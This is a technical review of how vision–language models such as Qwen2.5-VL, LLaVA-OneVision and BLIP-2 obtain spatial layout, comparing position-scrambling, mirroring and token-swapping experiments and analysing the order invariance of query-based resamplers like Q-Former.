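A model trained without rows or columns in its position ids can still find the right region of an image, so it must get the layout from the vision encoder or the token order. Three groups have looked for the source by editing trained models. Zhang and colleagues scrambled positions in one part of the model at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. Cui, Yang and colleagues mirrored positions and checked whether the model answered as if the image were mirrored. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, moved visual tokens from one image into another. All three groups' results point to the encoder as the main source, with some important exceptions.

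### Scrambling positions in either part

Zhang and colleagues also tested many edits milder than the shuffle of words and image that broke Qwen2.5-VL's output. They zeroed the position numbers, shuffled them, or gave every token the same one, without changing the pixels. Two of their models have a separate vision encoder. Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses rotary position codes in both the encoder and the language model, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B adds a learned position code in the encoder and numbers the tokens consecutively in the language model. Mono-InternVL-2B has no separately pretrained encoder. It adds a learned position code to the patches, and the language model does the visual processing.

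The table shows accuracy in per cent on What'sUp, on spatial questions about COCO photographs and, as a control, on questions about object attributes.

| Model | Questions | Unedited | Encoder positions scrambled | Language-model ids scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | What'sUp | 86.65 | 8.99 | 81.16 |
| | COCO, spatial | 87.32 | 34.93 | 81.40 |
| | Attributes | 90.79 | 85.85 | 87.92 |
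| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | What'sUp | 98.66 | 12.31 | 97.68 |
| | COCO, spatial | 86.61 | 23.91 | 72.52 |
| | Attributes | 94.33 | 95.84 | 94.27 |
| Mono-InternVL-2B | What'sUp | 37.45 | 22.47 | 9.53 |
| | COCO, spatial | 31.26 | 16.32 | 18.12 |
| | Attributes | 80.09 | 72.79 | 75.25 |

The edits in the last column probably affected only the image tokens, but the paper is inconsistent about this. According to the published caption, rows with an asterisk change text and image tokens, and all other rows change only text tokens. These rows have no asterisk, but the body of the paper describes another row without one as moving the image tokens, and the scores fit that description better. In one row without an asterisk, every edited token of LLaVA-OneVision got the id of the first token, and the model still answered 97.81% of What'sUp correctly. It would be very unlikely to do so if all the words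 of the question shared one position.

One result still doesn't fit, because the tokens of a still image share a single time id and shuffling time ids among them should change nothing. Yet Qwen2.5-VL scored 81.16% on What'sUp when the shuffle included time ids and 89.48% when it covered only the two spatial ids. The second score is higher than the unedited model's. Either two random shuffles happened to differ by eight points, or the edit changed something besides the image. In both cases, the 5.49-point loss is a rough figure.

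The encoder figure for Qwen2.5-VL, 8.99, is also mislabeled as a shuffle result in the main table. It is the average of two scores that the appendix lists for zeroed positions. The appendix's shuffled scores average 9.7, so the error makes little difference.

A bigger problem is that the encoder edits pushed both models well below the 25% expected from guessing on What'sUp, which losing layout information can't explain by itself. With its encoder positions zeroed, Qwen2.5-VL got none of the "left", "right" or "on" images right in one half of the test, and only 45.63% of the "under" images. Always answering "under" would have got every "under" image right, so the model must often have systematically chosen a wrong option or produced no valid option. The loss of layout information can therefore explain about 62 of the 77.66 points that Qwen2.5-VL lost, and about 74 of LLaVA-OneVision's 86.35.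 Those 62 and 74 points are still far more than the models lost when the language model's position ids were scrambled, and the attribute scores barely moved.

LLaVA-OneVision's results are clearer when only one axis of the encoder's position code changes. After the columns were shuffled, the model got 48.5% of the "left" images and 47.6% of the "right" images correct, but 92.2% of "on" and 84.5% of "under". As expected if it had lost the horizontal layout, the model could still tell that two objects were side by side but guessed which was on which side.

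Giving all image tokens the first token's position id left LLaVA-OneVision at 97.81% on What'sUp, while giving them the last token's id took it to zero. Both edits erase every difference between the patches' ids, so the missing layout can't explain the gap between the scores. The edits differ in the distance they put between the image and the words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the last position is special because a thumbnail of the whole image comes last in training. A score of zero on this test means broken output, and the 97.81% shows that the model can handle simple scenes without any layout in its ids.

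Scrambling the position ids hurt LLaVA-OneVision more on COCO photographs, lowering its accuracy by 14.09 points. Accuracy fell most on questions about two objects, from 79.32% to 30.23% when all patches had the first token's id. LLaVA-OneVision can cut large images into tiles that carry identical position codes from the encoder, and the ids may help it tell the tiles apart.

In Qwen2.5-VL, one of the two spatial ids seems to have no effect. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the id they call y, no single-image score changed by more than 0.34 points. Shuffling x raised the score on one half of What'sUp by 5.08 points and lowered one COCO score by 3.56. The original M-RoPE gives the slowest rotations to width, so their y is probably the width id.

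### The encoder-free model

In Mono-InternVL, the language model's ids probably matter about as much as the patch code, a clear difference from Qwen2.5-VL. On COCO, scrambling the patch code lowered accuracy by 14.94 points, and scrambling the ids lowered it by 13.14. On What'sUp, the ids appear to matter more, with a drop of 27.92 points against 14.98 for the patch code. But the model started at 37.45% on that benchmark, only about 12 points above chance, so a 77-point drop was impossible. Scrambling the ids also took it well below chance, so some of the 27.92-point drop has nothing to do with layout.

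The architecture may explain this difference. In the other two models, patches attend to one another through many encoder layers, so each token already reflects its surroundings when it reaches the language model. Mono-InternVL's language model has to assemble objects from raw patches, so it needs to know which patches are neighbours. A result from one small model with low scores is not conclusive, but it suggests that the encoder supplies the layout in the other models because it processes the image first, not because language models can't use position ids.

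### Mirroring one source at a time

Scrambling a position code can show that a model needs the code, but not that the code determines whether the model answers "left" or "right", because a damaged input may lower accuracy in many ways. Cui, Yang and colleagues therefore replaced each column number $w$ in a grid of $W$ columns with $W-1-w$, in either the encoder or the language model, and compared the answers with those for an image they had actually flipped. In separate edits that changed only the token order, they reversed the tokens within each row.

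| Left–right questions from CV-Bench, % | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as for the flipped image, no edit | 46.0 | 8.6 | 19.8 | 6.3 |
| Same answer as for the flipped image, encoder columns mirrored | 87.5 | 93.2 | 84.3 | 89.6 |
| Answers changed, encoder columns mirrored | 83.3 | 95.4 | 88.5 | 93.9 |
| Answers changed, language-model column ids mirrored | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
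| Answers changed, order only | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

The rows for changed answers count only questions that the model had answered correctly for both the picture and its mirror image. The exception is the order-only figures for Qwen2.5-VL, which cover all 383 questions.

A reverse test flipped the pixels but gave each patch its original column number in both the vision encoder and the language model, so only the appearance of the content and the token order were mirrored. The answer moved away from the flipped-image answer on 84.1% of questions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 76.0% in InternVL3-2B and 91.4% in Qwen3-VL-4B. The models therefore mostly followed the column numbers, even though the content of each patch was mirrored.

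Randomly permuting the encoder's position code or shifting it by half the image width also changes many two-option answers, but bounding boxes are harder to reverse by accident. Cui, Yang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to locate objects from descriptions such as "the one on the left", in pictures with a similar object on the other side. After they mirrored the code, 57.3% of the model's boxes matched the box it draws for the flipped image, up from 3.8%. A model that was only confused would rarely draw that box. Another third of the boxes matched none of the expected positions, so the edit also confuses the model. Its counting accuracy fell by 18.3 points, although flipping the image itself did not lower it, and the model could no longer read single printed words. About a third of its attempts began with the word's last letters in reverse.

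A few of the encoder's layers account for nearly all of the effect. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder has 32 layers: 28 restrict attention to small windows, and four let every patch attend to the whole image. In the 7B model, mirroring the columns in those four layers changed 95.4% of answers, as many as mirroring them in all 32. Mirroring them in all the windowed layers changed only 6.7%, as expected, because each window contains only a small part of the layout. Mirroring them in the last layer alone changed 72.5%, which could not be predicted from the design. Because each layer applies its own rotation, these results show which layers' rotations affect the output, but the position information may first form in other layers.

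### How strong are the null results?

The small effects on the language-model side count as evidence only if the edits were strong enough to matter. The id mirror was too weak in Qwen2.5-VL because the width ids rotate too slowly, and no angle changed by more than 0.0062 radians. In InternVL3-2B, which numbers its tokens in a single sequence, the mirror changed angles by 0.32 radians on average. But InternVL3's developers trained it with varying step sizes between visual ids, so it may have learned to rely less on those ids. Qwen3-VL had no such training and rotates its fastest width pairs thousands of times as fast as Qwen2.5-VL does, so its 2.0% is probably the most informative id result.

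The order-only mirror is also gentler than it sounds. Reversing each row of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns changes who can attend to whom only for pairs of tokens in the same row, a share of

$$\frac{W-1}{HW-1}$$

of all pairs. For a 24 by 24 grid this is 4%. Reversing the order of the rows instead changes the direction of attention for the other 96%. Cui, Yang and colleagues ran that edit on left–right questions as a control, and it changed only 3.7% of the answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 4.4% in the 7B model. Feeding the image column by column changed 3.1% and 3.9%. Taken together, these edits are much better evidence than the column mirror alone. One of them reverses exactly the left–right information in the order and the other two rearrange nearly the whole sequence, yet hardly any answers change.

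The results for questions about above and below are less clear. Reversing only the order of the rows changed 16.9% of these answers in the 3B model and 18.7% in the 7B model. If the models used row order to determine what is above, a reversal should have a larger effect than other rearrangements. Among questions that the models had answered correctly for both the picture and its vertical flip, the reversal changed 23.9% and 20.8% of answers, compared with 15.9% and 11.6% for shifting the rows by half the image height and about 12% for random row orders. This gap is too small to conclude that row order signals direction. In the 3B model, only about half of the answers that changed under the reversal also changed when the image itself was turned upside down.

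The language model's height ids also have some effect. Mirroring them changed between 4.2% and 12.1% of above–below answers in the two Qwen2.5-VL models and InternVL3-2B. Mirroring the encoder's rows changed many more, 45.5% to 69.8%, but that is not far from what random answers would give with two options. On What'sUp, the same edit changed 77.9% to 83.8%. The vertical options there are "on" and "under", and a picture of a cup on a table shows contact and support, which remain visible when the row numbers are mirrored. The evidence that direction comes from the encoder is therefore strong for left and right but weaker for the vertical axis.

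### How the encoder puts location into its tokens

A learned position embedding is added to each patch, so a token could carry its own location directly. Qwen's rotary encoder only adjusts attention scores, so location has to reach the tokens through the information that attention passes between them.

*Reading Images Like Texts* derives how this can happen. Suppose an image contains two objects, A and B, of one patch each, and B lies $\delta$ columns to the right of A. In one pair of components on the horizontal axis, A's attention score for B is

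$$\lVert q_A\rVert\lVert k_B\rVert\cos(\varphi+\delta\theta)=\lVert q_A\rVert\lVert k_B\rVert\,(\cos\varphi\cos\delta\theta-\sin\varphi\sin\delta\theta),$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between query and key before rotation. If B moves to the same distance on the other side, $\delta$ changes sign. The first term stays the same and the second reverses. A therefore takes in slightly more of B's value when B is on one side than when it is on the other, and this leaves opposite traces of "left" and "right" in A's own token. The derivation leaves out the softmax, but its main prediction holds in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the average differences between the two objects' tokens point in opposite directions for "left" and "right".

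The part that changes sign is small compared with the part that does not. The paper therefore tests speeding up the slow rotations in the vision encoder, without any training. This raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on the harder half of What'sUp from 53.16% to 58.25%. The 7B model, which started at 87.84%, gained only about one point.

In another test, the researchers replaced one object's tokens with the other's. The probability of the correct answer fell only from 0.909 to 0.858, and they conclude that a single object's tokens contain enough information to place it relative to the other. But the background tokens stayed in place and may also have encoded the layout, which could explain the small drop.

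### Moving tokens between images

Background tokens matter a great deal. In a revised version of the paper that traced the main spatial signal to the encoder, Cui, Prakash and colleagues used simple pictures of three items in a row or column, such as a red, a green and a blue square. They trained a linear classifier to tell from a square's visual tokens whether the square was on the left, in the middle or on the right. When they applied the classifier to the empty background, it gave whole vertical strips of the image the same label as the square they contained.

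In Gemma-3-4B, which adds a learned code at the start, these strips exist before the first attention layer. Background patches can't contain information about the squares there, so the classifier must be detecting each patch's own column. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the classifier starts at chance and reaches 100% by the tenth encoder layer, as one would expect if location builds up through attention. Later layers also encode a square's left-to-right rank. A classifier trained on both cases could tell whether a square at the same place in the image was the rightmost of three or the leftmost.

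To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers swapped tokens between pictures. For example, one picture had red, green and blue squares from left to right, and a second had them in reverse order. The researchers replaced the strip containing the red square in the first picture with the strip containing the red square in the second, and did the same for blue. Every place in the sequence kept its colour and position id, but the red tokens now came from the right side of a picture and the blue tokens from the left. When asked for the colour of the square to the left of the green one, Qwen2-VL-7B changed its answer from red to blue.

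In this experiment, position information from the encoder conflicted with the language model's own sources of position. The token order and position ids both placed red on the left, but the token contents placed it on the right, and the model's answer matched the contents. A full shuffle creates the same conflict by moving the tokens instead of their contents.

Swapping only the squares, without the surrounding strips, did not reliably change the answer. The authors conclude that the layout signal spreads over the background. However, in Qwen2-VL's 12 by 12 token grid, a square covers four tokens and a full-height strip four tokens wide covers 48, so swapping the strips replaces twelve times as much of the image. Swapping the strips but keeping the original squares would show how much the background contributes by itself.

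The strip swap also changed the answers of Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B. It changed Gemma-3-4B's answers about horizontal rows of squares but not about vertical columns. In Qwen3-VL, swapping the tokens at the language model's input had no effect. The swap worked only from the first layer onwards, because this model also feeds intermediate encoder features into its early layers.

Pixtral-12B is the exception. The swap worked only in layers 8 to 17 of its language model, which suggests that the language model builds the ordering itself. Pixtral answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly, and the authors suggest that this is because a signal from the encoder is missing. That explanation seems doubtful in general, since Pixtral correctly answered 90% of left–right and above–below questions about COCO photographs under a different question format.

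### Strengthening the encoder's signal

If the encoder's signal decides the answer, strengthening it should correct mistakes. Cui, Prakash and colleagues tested this on images that a model had got wrong. They took the directions that their classifiers had learned from tokens in COCO photographs, multiplied them by a strength between 1 and 15, and added them to all of each image's visual tokens. They asked each question with the two options in both orders and counted it as correct only if both answers were right, so guessing would score 25%.

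In Qwen2-VL-2B, this corrected 54.5% of the failures, compared with 13.1% for random directions. In Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 40.2% and 9.6%. These are upper bounds, because the researchers used the best strength for each question. With one strength for all questions, the rate for Qwen2-VL-2B was 42.6%. When they chose the strength on some of that model's failures and tested it on others, the rate was 32.3% for horizontal relations and 38.1% for vertical ones, compared with 16.1% and 19.0% for random directions. The test groups contained only 31 horizontal and 21 vertical failures.

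The edit that corrects failures can also make correct answers wrong. On the full set of 440 questions at a fixed strength, it raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy from 60.0% to 70.9%, but Gemma's only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because 18.5% of Gemma's previously correct answers became wrong.

It is unclear why the edit helps. As described, it adds the same vector to every token, which by itself does not make tokens on the left differ more from tokens on the right. Directions learned from horizontal relations also corrected 33.3% of vertical failures, close to the 35.2% corrected by vertical directions. The edit's effect links these directions to the model's spatial answers, but the strip swap is stronger evidence that the encoder's layout determines those answers.

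### A backup in the language model

To test what remains without the encoder's layout, Cui, Prakash and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square alone in the centre of an image, and took the background tokens from an empty image. All three squares then appeared to come from the centre, so only token order and position ids could distinguish their positions. Guessing would give 33% accuracy.

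| Accuracy without the encoder's layout, % | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 60 | 62 | 43 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 62 | 51 | 19 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57 | 64 | 54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 78 | 42 |

Apart from Pixtral, these models had scored between 96% and 100% on the same tasks. Most scores are still well above chance, so the language model can partly rebuild an ordering. In Qwen2-VL-7B, this happens in roughly layers 11 to 20, where swapping only the squares' tokens was now enough to change the answer. The rebuilt ordering records which square comes first but almost nothing about where it is in the image, whereas the encoder's signal contains both.

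Cui, Yang and colleagues found a weaker sign of the same effect on photographs. When they removed the column information from the encoder's code, left–right accuracy fell to chance (48.0–50.1%). Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered only 47 questions correctly for both the picture and its mirror image, and InternVL3-2B only 44. Mirroring both the token order and the ids in the language model changed about 30% of these answers, compared with almost none when the encoder was intact. Mirroring the order alone produced nearly all of this effect in both models. Some of the remaining correct answers may have been lucky guesses that almost any edit would change, so this is only a hint that the language model uses token order when it has no better source of position.

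A backup of this kind would help little with photographs, since accuracy stayed at chance. Three squares of equal size in a row are an easy case, because each occupies a compact group of tokens and the groups come in a simple order. In a photograph, objects share rows and their tokens alternate in the sequence.

The language model's more important contribution is turning locations into an answer. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that positions are readable inside the model before it determines how the objects are related, and that rough positions are enough for this step. Some errors may arise here. When Cui, Yang and colleagues swapped the two objects in questions that a model had answered wrongly, it gave the same relation again in 64% to 93% of cases, although "left" should have become "right". The model could be failing to connect the relation to the right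 object, mislocating the objects, or ignoring the second one, and the test can't distinguish between these causes.

Training can improve this step without changing the encoder. SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that other researchers trained further on spatial tasks, scores 8.0 points higher than the original on CV-Bench's questions about relations. When Cui, Yang and colleagues combined its language model with the original encoder, the gain was 9.2 points. The new encoder with the original language model scored 4.1 points lower than the original pair. At least for this test, the original encoder already supplied enough information about layout, but the original language model did not make full use of it.

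### Tolerating a shuffle without ignoring the layout

These results suggest that some LLaVA models lost little performance when their visual tokens were shuffled because each token carries information about its own location. A model that ignores the layout would also lose little, so the small loss alone isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

A mirror test can show whether position comes from the vision encoder or the language model. A model that ignored layout would answer a left–right question the same way for an image and its mirror image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B does this on only 8.6% of such questions, yet reversing the order of the visual tokens within each row changes only 2.9% of its answers. Its answers therefore depend heavily on the image's layout but very little on the order of the tokens.

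LLaVA-1.5 has not been given this test, and the conclusion may not apply to it. It did poorly on questions about layout even before any shuffling, so it may make little use of layout in photographs. Randomly shuffling the whole image also disrupts it more than any of the mirror edits, because shuffling separates the parts of every object.

Alam and colleagues attribute weak spatial reasoning to CLIP-style encoders and to flattening the image into a one-dimensional sequence. The role of the encoder fits the evidence here, since a model that takes its layout from the encoder will inherit the encoder's faults. The role of flattening is harder to reconcile with that evidence. However, Alam and colleagues trained variants of LLaVA with different encoders and position codes, while the mirror and swap experiments edit finished models. A finished model may not use its position ids because they were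 never very useful during training, and a model trained with better ids might rely on them more. According to Cui, Yang and colleagues, the two-dimensional codes in those LLaVA variants helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others.

Separately encoded tiles are an exception, because their tokens don't record which tile they came from. Cui, Yang and colleagues split images into left and right tiles for InternVL3-2B and omitted the usual thumbnail of the whole picture. Left–right accuracy fell from 73.1% to 66.7%. When they also swapped the two tiles in the sequence, it fell to 63.0%.

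The last step is small. The percentages suggest a test of 108 questions, which would make it a difference of four answers. A finer measure supports it. The model's preference for the correct option over the wrong one fell by 0.643 on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 0.395 to 0.901), so the odds of the correct answer roughly halved. Here the language model does use token order, because nothing else indicates which half of the picture is which.

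Reversing the order of the tile columns and of the tokens within them changed only 2.8% of left–right answers when InternVL3 used its normal tiling with the thumbnail restored. The thumbnail shows both objects in a single view, and its tokens carry positions for the whole picture.

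## Query-based resamplers such as Q-Former

In the models described so far, each visual token comes from a known part of the image, so its position in the sequence corresponds to a location. A resampler instead uses a fixed number of learned queries to collect information from the whole image and passes the language model one vector per query, so a vector's position no longer corresponds to a location. The order of these vectors is separate from the order of the image features that enter the resampler, and shuffling one has very different effects from shuffling the other.

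### Q-Former step by step

*BLIP-2* connects a vision encoder to a language model and keeps the weights of both frozen during training. All the image information the language model receives passes through a 188-million-parameter transformer called Q-Former and one linear map.

With the encoder ViT-L/14 and images of 224 by 224 pixels, there are 257 image features of 1,024 numbers each, one for every patch in a 16 by 16 grid and one for the class token. Q-Former starts from 32 learned query vectors of 768 numbers each, which are the same for every image. In each layer, the query vectors attend to one another in both directions. In every second layer, they then attend to the image features, which supply the keys and values. A feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. The last layer outputs 24,576 numbers in total, about 9% of the 263,168 in the image features. A linear map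 then converts the 32 vectors to the size of the language model's word vectors, and they go in front of the question.

Q-Former first trains on three tasks using captioned images, without the language model. In the first, it matches images with captions by comparing the caption with each of the 32 outputs and counting only the best match. In the second, it judges whether a caption belongs to an image by averaging 32 separate scores. In the third, it writes the caption, and every word can attend to all 32 queries. The frozen language model is added only in a second stage, where it writes text from the projected outputs.

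None of the three tasks depends on the order of the queries. Two of them take a maximum or an average over the queries, which is the same in any order, and in the third the words attend to queries that have no position code. The code in *modeling qformer* adds position codes to the text tokens before joining them to the queries, which get none. Swapping query 1 with query 20 throughout the first stage would change nothing else. The order begins to matter when the queries' outputs enter the language model.

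### The Perceiver Resampler and the Qwen-VL adapter

The Perceiver Resampler in *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) is older than Q-Former and uses the same idea. It has 64 learned queries and six layers. In each layer, the queries attend to the image features and to themselves in a single operation, because the model appends the queries' own keys and values to those of the features. The 64 outputs then go to Flamingo's cross-attention layers.

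The Perceiver Resampler adds a position code to the image features, but only for time. All features from one video frame get the same code, and a still image counts as a one-frame video. Alayrac and colleagues also tried codes for the spatial grid and saw no improvement. They suggest this is probably because Flamingo's vision encoder, a convolutional network, already puts spatial information into its features.

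In *Qwen-VL*, by contrast, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) gave the predecessor of Qwen2-VL an adapter with a single cross-attention layer and 256 queries. They used two-dimensional position codes because they were concerned that compression would lose positional detail. According to the code in *megatron_patch/model/qwen_vl/visual.py*, these codes are fixed sine and cosine patterns that the adapter adds to the queries and keys but not to the values.

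| | Q-Former | Perceiver Resampler | Qwen-VL adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned queries | 32 | 64 | 256 |
| Queries attend to one another | yes | yes | no |
| Position code added to image features | none | time only | row and column, in the keys |
| Outputs go to | the language model's input | cross-attention layers | the language model's input |

The entry "none" for Q-Former agrees with the implementation in vLLM, which passes the encoder's features to the cross-attention layers as they are.

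### Reordering the image features

Let the rows of $F$ be the image features and the rows of $Z$ the query vectors at some layer of Q-Former. Leaving out normalisation, cross-attention changes the query vectors to

$$Z' = Z + \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(ZW_Q)(FW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) F W_V .$$

If an experimenter replaces $F$ by $PF$, the keys and values move together, the permutation cancels as it does in any cross-attention, and $Z'$ stays the same. All the other operations in Q-Former involve only $Z$. Before the first layer, $Z$ consists of fixed parameters and cannot depend on the order of the features. If $Z$ is unaffected before a layer, it is also unaffected after it, and so on up to the last layer. Writing $R$ for the whole resampler,

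$$R(PF) = R(F) \quad \text{for every } P .$$

The language model then receives the same 32 vectors in the same order with the same position ids, so its answer cannot change, apart from rounding. This exact invariance, which the LLaVA models lack, requires no training.

The same proof covers the Perceiver Resampler when the input is a still image, because every feature then carries the same time code. The permutation moves only the image-feature rows, and the queries' own keys and values stay in place. With video, swapping features between frames before the model adds the time codes gives them the wrong times and can change the output, but swapping them afterwards has no effect.

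Position codes tied to places in the list remove the invariance. In the Qwen-VL adapter, the score of query $m$ for the feature at place $n$ is, before scaling,

$$s_{mn} = q_m \cdot (k_n + r_n),$$

where $k_n$ comes from the feature, $r_n$ comes from the code for place $n$, and $q_m$ includes the query's own code. A full shuffle of the features moves $k_n$ and the value that goes with it but leaves $r_n$ behind.

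Suppose there are two features, with values 10 and 20, and a query that scores their contents equally. The position code raises the score of the first position by $\ln 3$, so the query gives three quarters of its weight to the feature there. The output is $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 20 = 12.5$. Swapping the features while the codes stay in place changes the output to 17.5. Without the code, it would be 15 in either order. If the codes moved with their features, the output would stay at 12.5, because the adapter has no causal mask. An order-only edit to the adapter's input therefore doesn't change the output, but a full shuffle can change it a lot.

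The adapter adds no position codes to the values, so its codes affect which patches a query attends to but add no location information to the query's output vector. Any location information in that vector must come from the encoder's features. The language model might also get a rough location from which of the 256 queries produced the vector.

### Reordering the outputs

The proof does not cover the vectors that leave the resampler. Shuffling all 32 of Q-Former's outputs may well change the answer, but this reorders vectors that correspond to learned queries, whereas the same shuffle in LLaVA-1.5 reorders vectors that correspond to image patches.

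In *DeCo*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a Q-Former with 64 queries, arranged the queries as an 8 by 8 square, and mapped which image patches influenced each one. In a photograph of remote controls, the queries at (0,1) and (2,0), both near the top-left corner of the square, were nearly identical, and both drew on the bottom-right panel of the right-hand remote. A query's place in the list evidently does not correspond to a place in the image.

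There is some reason to think the language model depends on the order of Q-Former's output vectors, since Q-Former was trained to produce input for a frozen language model, and the vector from query 5 always came fifth. One could test this by shuffling BLIP-2's projected vectors and asking questions about objects, attributes and positions. If the model relies on the usual order, accuracy should fall on all three kinds of question. A drop only on questions about position would mean that the queries had come to represent image regions.

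Q-Former offers a check on such an experiment. Its queries attend to one another without a mask or position codes, so it is permutation equivariant in its queries. Applying the inverse permutation to the 32 learned vectors before the first layer should therefore cancel the shuffle exactly, and if it doesn't, the code has a mistake.

BLIP-2 also comes with two kinds of language model, which *From Pixels to Prompts* describes as wired slightly differently. Comparing them would help locate the cause of any loss from reordering. OPT is a decoder with a causal mask. FlanT5 reads the visual tokens and the prompt in an encoder with two-way attention, where position enters only through the distances between tokens. If each visual token kept its old position id, reordering could still affect OPT through the mask, but it could not affect FlanT5.

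In the Qwen-VL adapter, an output's position in the sequence may correspond to a location in the image. The 256 queries have position encodings from a 16 by 16 grid, and the image features have position encodings from the patch grid. In the first part of training, 224 by 224 pixel images gave 256 features, or one per query, and later 448 by 448 pixel images gave 1,024, or four per query. The adapter could learn to make each query gather information from its own part of the image, although the design doesn't force this. If it did, the outputs would be roughly in raster order, and shuffling them would resemble shuffling all the visual tokens in a LLaVA model.

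### Spatial tests from 2023 and 2024

Resamplers did poorly in early comparisons of connectors. Cha, Kang and colleagues (2023) compared a resampler with a linear projector in *Honeybee* and found the resampler weaker on six spatial tasks from three benchmarks. They attribute this to a loss of local detail. In one example, the resampler took information mainly from a man in the picture and little from the meals, the cups and the people in the background.

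One alternative, the C-Abstractor, passes the grid of features through convolutional blocks, averages neighbouring features to reduce their number, and applies more convolutional blocks. The related D-Abstractor keeps learned queries, but each query samples features near its own reference point in the image. These points are spread evenly at the start of training.

In 2024, Yao and colleagues found the same ranking with a Q-Former, which had a spatial average of 40.9, compared with 54.4 for the C-Abstractor and 56.4 for a linear projector. Their connector, DeCo, averages neighbouring patches and applies linear layers. They report that it outperformed earlier compressive connectors by 7.1% on visual localisation and by 0.9% on general benchmarks.

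These results do not isolate the effect of order invariance, because the connectors also differ in what each output vector covers. The connectors that did well need the features in raster order, since convolution and pooling depend on which features are neighbours. Q-Former, which had the lowest score, does not need that order. But pooling also guarantees that every region of the image contributes to some output, while 32 or 64 free queries may all attend to the same few objects, as in the picture of the remote controls.

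Free queries can also blur positions by averaging. Suppose an image 24 patches wide contains two identical cups, in columns 3 and 21, and one query attends equally to both. If the features encode the column number, the query receives the average, 12, where there is no cup. An output that averages a two-by-two block of patches is off by at most about one column. The blurring comes from summarising distant patches in one vector, so it would be the same even if the query had access to the order of the features.

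The gap of only 2.0 points between the C-Abstractor and the linear projector suggests that compression by itself need not lower scores much. Most of the 15.5-point gap between Q-Former and the linear projector must then come from how Q-Former compresses, or from how well it had learned to do so. Yao and colleagues support the second explanation, arguing that a connector with learned queries is harder to train and noting that Qwen-VL needed 1.4 billion image–text pairs for pretraining. Averaging, by contrast, requires no learning. When every connector gets the same training, the one that learns most slowly may score low for that reason alone.

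Flamingo provides a more direct test of whether a resampler performs worse without spatial information. Alayrac and colleagues added spatial position encodings to the features, which would have removed the invariance to token order, but performance did not improve. They give no figures, and their benchmarks were mainly captioning and general questions, so they could have missed a benefit for questions about layout.

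### What a retrained Q-Former can recover

If the loss of spatial information comes from training, further training should repair it without changing the design. Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues tested this in *Lost in Space* (2024) with two Q-Formers, one from BLIP-2's first training stage and one from InstructBLIP, a later version trained to follow instructions. They attached a single linear layer to the query outputs. In one condition, they trained only this layer to measure the spatial information already available in the outputs. In the other, they trained the layer and the Q-Former together.

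The study used three tests. In RefCOCOg, the model must locate a described object with a box. In VSR, it must judge whether a caption gives the right relation between two objects. Region Cell Matching divides the image into a three-by-three grid, and the model must judge whether an object is in the named cell. Random guessing would score 50% on the last two tests. ViLT, in the last column, is a model of similar size that works on image patches directly.

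| Accuracy, % | BLIP-2, frozen | BLIP-2, retrained | InstructBLIP, frozen | InstructBLIP, retrained | ViLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCOg | 30.26 | 71.72 | 19.92 | 69.34 | 68.93 |
| VSR | 64.97 | 80.50 | 55.72 | 76.99 | 71.53 |
| Region Cell Matching | 69.49 | 81.35 | 63.08 | 80.86 | 83.25 |

The retrained Q-Former from BLIP-2 draws the right box more than twice as often as the frozen one and does slightly better than ViLT. Q-Former is invariant to the order of the features, so it must have taken the location from the features themselves. The retrained model found objects despite this invariance, so the frozen Q-Former's low scores have another cause.

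The frozen outputs might have contained the locations in a form that one linear layer could not extract, so Pantazopoulos and colleagues tried classifiers with two and four layers. The BLIP-2 score on RefCOCOg rose only to 34.49%, and the InstructBLIP score rose from 19.92% to the same figure. The identical figures may be a copying error, but even if both are right, they are far below the scores after retraining. Taking the vectors from earlier layers of Q-Former didn't help either.

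Pantazopoulos and colleagues blame the training tasks, which reward matching captions to images and writing captions, but don't require the model to keep track of individual objects. The frozen Q-Former did better on objects with large boxes and worse on objects far from the centre. This would be expected if it had learned to summarise the main subject of a photograph, which is what a caption usually describes.

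BLIP-2 was trained on randomly cropped and horizontally flipped images, which could also explain some of the loss of spatial information. Unless the captions changed to match, an image captioned as a dog to the left of a cat sometimes showed the dog on the right. Flipping would therefore weaken the training signal for left and right, and cropping would weaken it for absolute position. This explanation is inferred from the published settings. One could test it by checking whether a frozen Q-Former is worse at left and right than at above and below, since the images were never flipped vertically.

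The scores for individual types of relation are less informative. The BLIP-2 Q-Former's score on VSR's "directional" relations rose from 42.05% to 75.00%, the largest gain of any category. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 88 captions, so the starting score could be the result of guessing.

The retraining results do not entirely rule out compression as a cause of lost spatial information. In these tests, Q-Former received the description together with the image, so it could focus on the described object. In vLLM's implementation of BLIP-2, Q-Former receives only the image, and its 32 vectors must hold the information needed for any question that follows. Storing the bounding box of one named object is much easier than storing the layout of a whole scene.

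A resampler also makes such losses harder to repair later. In the patch-reading models that Cui, Prakash and colleagues tested, token order partly made up for missing layout information. The order of Q-Former's 32 output vectors contains no layout information, so if the vectors themselves don't encode a location, the language model has no other source for it.

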